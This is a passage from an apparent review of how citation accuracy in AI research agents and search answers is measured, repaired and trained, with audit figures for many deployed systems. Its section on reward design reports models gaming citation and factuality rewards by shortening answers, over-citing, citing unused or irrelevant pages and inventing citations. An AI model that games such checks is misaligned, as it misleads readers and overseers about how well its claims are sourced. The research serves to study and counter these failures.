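The system with the higher true recall still gets the higher score, but the scores are inaccurate. A system with a true recall of 95% scores 86%. Out of 1,000 statements from that system, the judge would flag 45 of the 50 unsupported ones and 95 supported ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

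Walters and colleagues guarded against false alarms by letting a model approve citations on its own but not reject them. The model had to quote a supporting passage from the page for each approval, word for word, and a person decided or confirmed every verdict against a citation. This focuses people's time on the verdicts where the model's errors would most distort a low error rate, but the model can still approve a bad citation.

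### Choices that change the score

Two careful teams can check the same answers with the same judge and publish very different figures. The treatment of partial support may be the most important reason. TREC gives it half credit, so the weighted score for a set of citations is

(full × 1 + partial × 0.5) / all citations checked

The labels from the 22 topics that the NIST assessors judged unaided show how much this matters:

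| Credit for partial support | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Half | 53.1% | 64.1% |
| Full | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Both columns describe the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. Someone could truthfully report that 41% of the citations hold up, or 82%.

The size of the claim similarly affects the score. A sentence with three facts, two of them supported, scores 0 as a sentence and 2/3 as separate claims. Splitting long sentences scores them more fairly, but the program that splits them can change the meaning or drop a condition. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences for this reason, so a sentence fails if one detail is unsupported.

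*ALiiCE* (2024) points out that checking citations against whole sentences can also make good citations look redundant. Suppose an agent writes "Output per hour rose 4% in 12 departments, and productivity rose an estimated 1% across all 17". It cites page C, which is the university's evaluation, and a magazine article that gives both figures. The article supports the whole sentence, but C supports only the second half. ALCE's rule therefore marks C as irrelevant, although C is the original source of the 1% estimate.

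How much text a citation mark covers can matter even more. If a four-sentence paragraph has one mark at the end and the cited page supports all four sentences, recall is 100% when the mark covers the whole paragraph and 25% when it covers only the last sentence.

Some evaluations also count sentences that don't really need a citation. In both TREC tests, any sentence without one counts as "no support", even a general opening line. One system in the 2024 test had a weighted precision of 0.698 and a weighted recall of 0.445. The assessors checked only the first citation on each sentence, so the gap comes entirely from uncited sentences, which made up roughly a third of the system's answers. Checking only the first citation also means a sentence whose support is spread over two pages can't get full marks.

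A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the page it is given. Li and colleagues traced 26.8% of the judge errors they examined to the model getting only an extract of a web page that the annotators had seen in full. Giving the judge the whole page avoids this, but long inputs may not fit within its limit. *ALiiCE* notes that several long passages together could exceed the short input limit of ALCE's judge, so that the relevant part was never processed. Newer models can take in far more text, though a developer may still cut pages short to save money.

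Finally, pages can change after the agent reads them. If the local paper later corrects page B, an accurate citation will seem to contradict its source. Walters and colleagues used archived pages, which is fairer for judging whether the agent reported its source correctly. A publisher who wants to know whether readers can still verify an answer should also check the live page.

### Testing whether the model relied on the page

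None of these checks measures reliance. Wallat and colleagues tested it with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from real users and had answers in Wikipedia. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved documents and added citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different document.
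3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether the model repeated the phrase and cited the altered document for it.

A phrase without context is not evidence for a claim, so Wallat and colleagues treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

| Document with the added phrase | How often the model cited it |
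|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| One the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated the original phrase in 63–70% of cases, and the percentages appear to cover only those.

The paper's abstract uses the highest figure to claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But the experiment only shows how often the model cites a document that is already on the right subject once a phrase matching the answer has been planted in it, and few ordinary pages contain such a planted phrase. The model may also have taken its answer from the original document and then cited the altered one as well because it contained the same words. That would be a careless citation, but the answer would still have come from the research.

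Wallat and colleagues also tested only one model, a compressed version of a 2024 model, with a prompt that has it write the answer first without citations and then again with them. That format may encourage the model to choose citations by matching wording. The test also assumes that the added phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. They acknowledge that it could, and they call for tests on more models. The evidence is good enough to show that this kind of citation happens, but not how often it happens with today's research agents.

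They describe a more direct test that they didn't run, which is to change the relevant fact in the cited document. In the four-day-week example, a developer could change 4% to 7% in the agent's copy of page A. If the agent then reports 7%, it is using the page. If it still reports 4% and cites A, the figure came from elsewhere, perhaps page B or the model's memory.

A reader who opens the cited page and finds support for the claim doesn't need to know whether the agent relied on that page, but a developer does, as does anyone who checks a few citations and then trusts the rest. If the agent chooses its citations by matching words, good results on that sample show that matching pages were easy to find. They provide little evidence about claims for which no such page exists.

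Training a model on citation recall alone would reward it for citing pages it never used. A sentence written from memory gets a recall of 0 if it has no citation, but 1 if the model afterwards finds a matching page and cites it. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model that answers from memory should instead cite itself or leave the citation out.

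## Correcting unsupported claims and training models to cite

When a claim fails the check, an agent or an editor can move its citation, weaken the claim to match what the source says, find another source or delete the claim.

| Correction | When it is right | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move the citation | Another page the agent has read supports the claim as it stands | Picking a page only because its wording matches |
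| Weaken the claim | The cited page supports something narrower or less certain | Later sentences may still depend on the stronger version |
| Find another source | The claim matters to the answer, and no page collected so far settles it | A search for agreement will often find some |
| Delete the claim | A search finds no support, or the claim isn't worth a search | The answer may lose something true and useful |

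Trying them in that order usually makes sense, because moving a citation takes little work and a later stage can't restore a deleted claim. If the source contradicts the claim, the agent should correct the claim to match the better evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes a procedure of this kind, which picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for independent evidence on each. The procedure then keeps the supported claims, corrects the contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest.

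Suppose the four-day-week answer says "the trial raised productivity by 4%" and cites page A, the council's report. The right correction is to weaken the sentence to "In the 12 of 17 departments that completed the trial, output per hour rose 4%." This restores the departments and the measure, and replaces "raised" with "rose" because an increase during a trial doesn't show that the trial caused it. Deleting the sentence would lose a valid result. Moving the citation to page B, the news story, would probably pass a judge model's check because the story's wording is so close to the sentence's, but readers would still take 4% as the result for the whole city.

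Changing which retrieved document a citation points to can fix a large share of citation errors. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) examined a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. For one anonymised model, about 80% of the facts that the cited documents didn't support appeared in another document the model had received. For three other models, the share was 67% to 91%. The researchers wrote programs that compare each fact with every retrieved document and cite the closest matches. A simple version, based mostly on shared keywords, raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% in relative terms and took about 0.015 seconds per fact. Asking a language model to choose the document raised it by only 7% and took about 1.6 seconds. The test had just 50 questions, and because the programs always choose a document, even an invented fact keeps a citation.

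### Why repairs cost coverage

Chaganti tested three repairs on short briefs written by the 4-billion-parameter model from the reading experiment. The combined score is the share of cited claims that are supported, multiplied by source coverage.

| Version of the brief | Cited claims supported | Source coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 16.8% |
| Unsupported claims dropped | 68.9% | 26.7% | 18.4% |
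| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 19.7% |
| Citations reattached | 67.2% | 27.5% | 18.5% |

All three repairs raised support by similar amounts. The repaired briefs also scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than the draft on the combined score, but Chaganti concludes that none beat it. Chaganti reports no significance test for this comparison, so the differences may be due to chance.

Dropping claims raised support by 58% in relative terms but cut coverage by 31%, so the combined score, which is their product, rose by only 9%. When a repair removes a weak claim or changes its citation, the brief may stop citing a relevant paper. Repairs also come too late to help with papers that the search missed, or with claims that the model wrote after seeing too little of a source. Giving the model more of each source before it wrote raised support without lowering coverage. The changes to AI-Q that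 Hirsch and colleagues tested also acted before or during the writing.

However, the combined score may penalize repairs too heavily, because it counts a relevant paper as covered even if the paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Some of the lost coverage therefore probably came from removing bad citations, and a reader might reasonably prefer the repaired brief.

### RARR and later methods

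Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, combined rewriting with a new search. Their system used PaLM, a Google model of the time, and worked on text that a model had written without citations:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover every point in the text, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?"
2. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. PaLM checks whether the text and the passage give the same answer.
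4. If they differ, PaLM changes the text as little as possible. In this example, "about every 45 minutes" becomes "about every 2 hours".
5. The system attaches up to five passages as evidence.

People judged the results against those of EFEC, an earlier editing model that used the same evidence:

| Text | Editor | Sentences supported, before | Sentences supported, after | Original intent fully kept |
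|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Answers to factual questions | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC's support scores were higher partly because it often reduced a whole passage to one sentence, which is easier to support. RARR kept far more of the original text but left most sentences without full support. It tended to keep claims it found no evidence for, including invented ones.

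RARR's mistakes show why a corrected answer needs another check. In one case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. In another, it replaced the network that first aired a 1980s television series with a channel that now shows repeats.

The wording of a search also affects which sources it finds. One text stated that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence turned up an article that made the same claim, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article that named South Carolina. An agent that needs another source should therefore search with a neutral question instead of the claim.

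Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, tried to improve on RARR with stronger models, though these are now old too. Their method, FIDES, splits an answer into single facts, replaces pronouns with names and searches for each fact. The table shows an automatic support score, from 0 to 100, on one set of factual questions:

| Model | RARR, before and after editing | FIDES, before and after editing |
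|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.8 → 55.6 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| Gemini | 45.4 → 55.3 | 63.3 → 65.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.3 → 54.0 | 53.1 → 53.2 |

With GPT-3.5 and Gemini, FIDES scored higher before editing than RARR did after it. Its advantage came mostly from finding better evidence, and editing added less than two points.

Current models also need evidence to correct themselves. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revise their own research reports. Without any sources, the revisions gained only 0.4 and 1.1 points on experts' scoring criteria, which could be chance. When the models also received extracted evidence for and against each main claim, the gains were 4.4 and 12.0 points. These scores measure the general quality of a report, so the researchers also tested whether its conclusions went beyond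 the evidence. In this test, the models wrote the reports again under different conditions:

| Condition | Overstated conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

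The instructions helped most when the model was given the pages. One original report recommended only "soft and probabilistic" protection of what a model has already learned, although its sources also supported freezing parts of the model completely. The new version listed both. The percentages are approximate because a judge model made the assessments, and a person agreed with the judge on only 62% of the conclusions it flagged.

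Asking an agent to revise a whole report is risky. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep research agents. The agents made most of the changes users requested but damaged 16–28% of the content they had previously covered. When told only to reflect and revise, OpenAI's agent lost 2 to 10 points of citation support and Perplexity's lost 56 to 67. Better prompts and a separate revising agent did not solve the problem. A safer design would give the model only the unsupported sentence and its evidence, then have a program insert the revised sentence into the report. RARR similarly guarded against damage by rejecting unusually large edits.

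### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Training can also make errors less likely. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that received higher rewards. Developers of search agents often reward only a correct final answer, so an agent can get the full reward by guessing or by checking only one or two of the conditions in a question.

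Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, a paper at the ACL conference, added a reward for the steps that lead to the answer. Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements that a judge can check separately. For example, take the question "Which university evaluated the four-day week that 12 of a city's 17 departments completed?" It could become:

- [City] tried out a four-day week.
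- In [city], 12 of 17 departments completed the trial.
- [University] evaluated the trial in [city].

The reward then depends on three checks. A judge model first checks whether the agent's final response names the city and the university. It next checks whether the cited pages support each completed statement, using only the text the agent retrieved from them. Finally, a program checks that the supported statements connect to the answer through shared names, so a well-sourced fact about another city's trial would add nothing to the reward.

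The share of statements that pass all three checks is s. The total reward is

R = (1 − α) × correct + α × correct × (s / highest s in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group is a set of attempts at the same question, and α was 0.3 in the main experiment. Suppose an agent answers correctly and 5 of its 10 statements pass, while 8 pass in the best attempt in its group. Its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 5/8, or about 0.89. The reward for a wrong answer is 0, regardless of its citations.

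Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 2,234 questions. The table gives their accuracy on four tests with the longer of two context limits:

| Test | 4B, answer reward only | 4B, with citation reward | 30B, answer reward only | 30B, with citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 14.7% | 17.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 41.3% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 57.7% |
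| GAIA | 41.1% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 56.3% |

The average gain was 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. With the shorter limit, which matched the training, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6.

These scores measure correct answers. To assess the evidence, the researchers looked at BrowseComp questions that every version of the 30B model had solved. Before reinforcement learning, the cited pages supported 6.2 of the about ten statements per question. Training on the answer alone lowered this to 5.3, while training with the citation reward raised it to 6.6.

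The reward doesn't check whether each citation is on the right sentence, because the judge is given all the cited pages together. An agent could swap the citations between two statements and earn the same reward. The method also relies on artificial questions that break neatly into statements. Many real research questions don't, but the 30B model's scores for open-ended reports also rose, from 39.3 to 42.0.

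### Rewarding citations that the model relies on

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward that needs neither human labels nor a judge model. It tests what happens to a sentence when the cited text is removed from the input, and when the cited text is all that remains:

reward = log P(sentence | cited text only) − log P(sentence | everything except the cited text)

If the model has a 0.4 probability of writing the same sentence from the cited text alone and a 0.04 probability from the rest of the input, the citation's reward is log(0.4 / 0.04), or about 2.3. The reward is high when the cited text makes the sentence much more likely than the rest of the input does. This comes closer than a judge model to measuring how much the model relied on the cited text.

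The researchers applied the reward to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already cited individual sentences. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and the program kept the set with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the better citations raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Answer quality hardly changed.

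Copies can distort this reward. In the four-day-week example, removing page A would barely change the probability of "productivity rose 4%", because page B would still be there. Citing both pages would earn a higher reward than citing A alone, even though B adds no evidence. The reward also can't correct a misleading sentence, since it scores only the citations.

### Earning the reward without being more faithful

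A model can satisfy a citation reward by making only claims that are easy to support. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar problem with a reward for the share of facts in an answer that are correct. The model learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact scores as well as fifty. If detail is also rewarded, a model can still raise its score by filling an answer with correct facts that have little to do with the question.

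Some citation rewards allow a similar shortcut. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an open-source research agent, a claim without a citation gets full marks for recall if the judge decides it doesn't need one. A report full of obvious statements could therefore score well on recall. The design also rewards precision and valid source IDs, and the published formula alone doesn't show whether the agent learned to use this shortcut.

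There is clearer evidence that models learn to cite too much. The citations with the highest reward in *SelfCite* tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues trained on them without correcting for length, the model cited about 153 tokens at a time, up from 84. On one set of questions, precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%, and F1 was lower than before training. They fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%.

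Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited addresses per response, to stop the agent from earning rewards by citing large numbers of pages. When they trained without the check that connects the statements to the answer, the agent learned to find things that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with its answer, and the 4B model's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

People also tailor systems to the scoring. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to generate fact-checking articles. If an article mentioned a source file without citing it, a program added the file to the citations so it would count towards recall and coverage. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't link the source to any particular claim. The added citations could therefore raise the score without giving readers any more evidence for the article's claims.

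It is less certain whether ordinary training teaches models to invent citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The further training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased this rate in the trained versions but not, overall, in the base models. Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

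This fits the idea that models learn to look well sourced, but Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". The study predicted that invention would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't, and the models may have just been following the instruction to cite. They were open-weight models answering from memory, so the rates don't apply to agents that search. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

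None of these studies shows a research agent learning to word its claims to pass a particular citation judge. A developer can guard against this by testing the agent with a judge that wasn't used in its training. Chaganti took a similar precaution, using one model to check claims during the repair and a model from a different family to score the result.

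## How often citations in deployed systems hold up

In audits of AI answers, the share of citations that hold up has ranged from under 20% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the auditors counted, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each audit was done.

### An early audit

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human judges to check the citations in four search products. On average, 51.5% of generated sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The products have changed so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

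Among the four products, those whose answers people found more useful tended to have less precise citations. The correlation was -0.96, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, but with so few products the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0 to almost -1. The products also differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that imprecise citations make answers more useful, or that useful answers need them.

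### Deep research reports

Some of the highest scores come from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 difficult research tasks. About 78% to 94% of citations supported the statements they were attached to, depending on the system.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues got lower figures from a similar generation of products. They put 303 questions to public search chatbots and deep research agents, and report results as of 27 August 2025. A language model split each answer into statements and decided which of the listed pages supported each one. On 100 of these decisions, the model's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human labels, which the paper calls moderate agreement.

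| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements with no support on any listed page | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com, search | 68.3% | 30.8% | 51.6% |
| Bing Copilot, search | 65.8% | 23.1% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity, search | 49.0% | 31.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 39.8% | 47.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5, search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
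| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| You.com, ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% | 0.0% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research reports averaged about six citations, and 58% of them (three to four) supported their statements. Yet the third column implies that its reports averaged only about 0.2 relevant statements with any support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the model classed as irrelevant to the question. For three of the systems, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones also add up to exactly 100%, although they are percentages of different totals. The third column is therefore uncertain, especially for deep research. Gemini's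 citation accuracy is also uncertain, because it is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

The last column covers 168 debate questions. An answer counts as one-sided if it lacks either points in favour or points against. The questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so a one-sided answer was partly what the user asked for. However, GPT-5's deep research agent also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate. Two people with opposite views could each get a cited report that agreed with them, and both reports might pass a citation check.

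Deep research didn't reliably fix this. Copilot's rate rose from 48.7% to 94.8%, while Perplexity's fell from 83.4% to 63.1%. Tone improved more clearly. At most 19.6% of any deep research agent's answers were both one-sided and strongly confident, compared with up to 81.6% for the search chatbots.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three questions that a single citation score can blur: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. They ran 14 models in a research agent of their own, so the results describe the models and not the companies' finished products. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the pages, and a judge model assessed relevance and support. These are the results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

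| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
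| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links worked and most led to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported the claims in 38.9% to 76.8% of cases. For the three open-weight models, the figure was 24.4% to 51.4%, and they often failed to produce a report with citations. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more do so less accurately, because they have more passages to distinguish.

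The paper reports a sample of 130 questions, some of them from *DeepResearch Bench*. However, every success rate it reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and several, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 questions, so each model probably answered about 30. Those answers still contain many citations (GPT-5.4 alone had 2,159 link checks), but citations from the same report tend to succeed or fail together, so small differences between models mean little.

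There is less evidence about newer models. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 40 tasks and scored their evidence on a 100-point scale. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1.

These scores combine the quality of the sources with how well the evidence supports the claims, so they aren't support rates. Part of each score also comes from comparing a report with those of the other eight systems, so adding a weak system could raise the others' scores. The automatic evaluator agreed with people less on evidence than on any of the other four qualities, matching their preferences for only 58.75% of 80 pairs of reports. *CompareDR* suggests that ChatGPT's evidence was better than Gemini's, but it doesn't measure what share of GPT-6's citations hold up.

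### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
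| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models suffer from information overload. This is plausible, since ChatGPT also cited less accurately in the older *WebCiteS* experiment when it had more numbered pieces to choose from, but the design of Onweller and colleagues' study allows other explanations.

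The paper doesn't report how many citations are behind each point, but the percentages imply a minimum. GPT-5.4 must have had at least 14 citations at 2 calls and 120 at 150 calls, and Claude at least 5 and 19. Even with these minimums, GPT-5.4's fall would be hard to explain by chance, since the 95% interval would be roughly 52% to 92% at 2 calls and 11% to 24% at 150. Claude's fall would be from 4 out of 5 citations to 11 out of 19, which could easily be chance if those were the only two points, but the fairly steady decline across all seven settings makes that less likely.

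It is also unclear how much of each page the judge was given. For the relevance check, the researchers cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a limit for the support check, but in their outline of the procedure, both checks use the same fetched text. If the cut applied to both, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence appeared only after the cut, because it was instructed to fail anything absent or uncertain. Agents that search for longer may find more long documents, in which case the cut would lower their scores the most.

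The score also depends on how sentences are paired with citations. A citation at the end of a passage is checked against every uncited sentence before it. Suppose one sentence gives the council's 4%, the next gives the university's 1%, and a single citation to the university's evaluation follows. This counts as one success and one failure, but if the citation covered only its own sentence, it would count as correct. An agent that makes more searches may also write longer passages with the same single citation at the end. Its score would then fall even if it interpreted its sources just as accurately. The paper doesn't report how answer length changed.

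The models' scores in the main test don't fit a simple effect of search depth either. The frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls in that test, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it did at any setting above 2 in the search-depth experiment.

In the experiment, long runs got worse citation scores under this method, especially with GPT-5.4. Researchers would need to keep report length and the number of claims fixed to show that the searching itself was responsible. Limiting an agent to a few searches would be a poor response, because an agent that stops early can miss the evidence against a false page, as GPT-5.4 often did in *DRNoise*.

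### Real sources on the wrong claims

A citation can point to a real paper on a completely different subject. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The only error is the article number, since the figure is roughly right and the model's text names the correct trial.

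Jeong gave three open-weight models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, about 0.7% pointed to a record that didn't exist. The first count was more than ten times too high because it included records that had temporarily failed to load. Jeong then had two judge models read the title and abstract of each real source. The support figures come from the first judge, GLM-5.1.

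| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | No support, judged by GLM-5.1 | No support, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

In the paper's main result, 15.9% of real citations don't support their claims. Only 37.4% fully support them, so the result depends far more on how partial support is counted than on the choice of judge. The 15.9% also mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which wrote 72% of the citations. Weighting the three models equally gives 30.0%, but that puts a lot of weight on GLM-5.1's 97 citations.

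A judge that reads only abstracts could miss evidence in the full paper, but a check of 149 citations against full texts gave a similar rate of 16.1%. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise found fewer unsupported citations than the judges did, and medical experts haven't checked any yet. Jeong also found that about 74% of the citations in the benchmark's reference answers, which a language model wrote, didn't support their claims, although almost all were real, so the benchmark doesn't use those citations as correct answers.

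Sometimes the agent has found the right page but cited a different one. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied chat logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' developer interfaces. They split the answers into claims and looked for support in a fixed order:

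| Where they found support | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The citation immediately after the claim | 30–46% |
| A page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite | 14–53% (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) |
| None of the cited or returned pages | At least 15–20% |

Other citations in the same answer supported most of the remaining claims. The ranges cover different platforms and both set-ups, so they don't add up to 100%.

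The second row suggests that many apparently unsupported claims do have a source, which the agent never showed the reader. But the model may not have relied on that source. In the users' logs, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 addresses per prompt, and one of that many pages may well contain a given claim by coincidence. A judge model rated the claims with no support anywhere lowest for factual accuracy. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

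To protect users' privacy, Amani and colleagues used a small model from each company to judge that company's answers. The models' judgments matched people's 93% of the time on a sample, but the scores aren't a fair basis for ranking the chatbots because each company's answers were judged by a different model.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Two audits in 2026 reached very different conclusions about them.

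From 13 March to 21 April, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast split these into 98,020 claims and checked each against all the readable pages that the overview cited. It found that 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine, lacked proper support:

- The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims.
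- They contradicted 2.7%.
- They disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

Two annotators checked 100 verdicts and ended up agreeing with 98. The rate could still be too high, because the researchers didn't read the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every claim they might have, the rate would be 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the figures on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

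For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected overviews from 16 to 18 September for 3,611 health questions from OpenAI's HealthBench test. HallOumi, a small open-source classifier, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. In one unsupported statement, an overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

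HallOumi was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, it classified 54% as supported, while people judged 67% to be supported. Correcting for this raises the overall estimate of supported statements to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues found 94.8% for health, far above the top of that range.

Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and that the two studies used different judges. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the difference, because HallOumi's support rate was 52.2% even for their simplest questions, compared with 46.3% for the most complex. The 94.8% also comes from only 74 overviews, all for trending searches. Another likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas the health study checked only statements with a citation attached. Xu and colleagues also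 counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only in vaguer terms.

The health study also scored the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found practically no correlation between citation support and medical accuracy. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and a citation check can't detect omissions, so the result doesn't show that support is useless for judging a claim. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may write from memory and find citations afterwards, but their data can't show whether it does.

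### Why the figures differ

| Audit | What it tested | What counted as success | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023 | Four search products | The citation supports its sentence | People | 74.5% |
| *DeepResearch Bench*, 2025 | Research agents and search chatbots | The citation supports its statement | Language model | 78–94% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Search chatbots and research agents | The citation supports its statement | Language model | 31–79% |
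| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | 11 frontier models in one agent | The citation supports its sentence and any uncited ones before it | Language model | 39–77% |
| Jeong, 2026 | Three open-weight models, biomedical questions | The abstract supports at least part of the claim | GLM-5.1 | 84% (37% for full support) |
| Amani and colleagues, 2026 | Four chatbots, everyday prompts | The citation right after the claim supports it | A small model from the same company | 30–46% |
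| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | AI Overviews, trending searches | Any page the overview cites supports the claim | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% |
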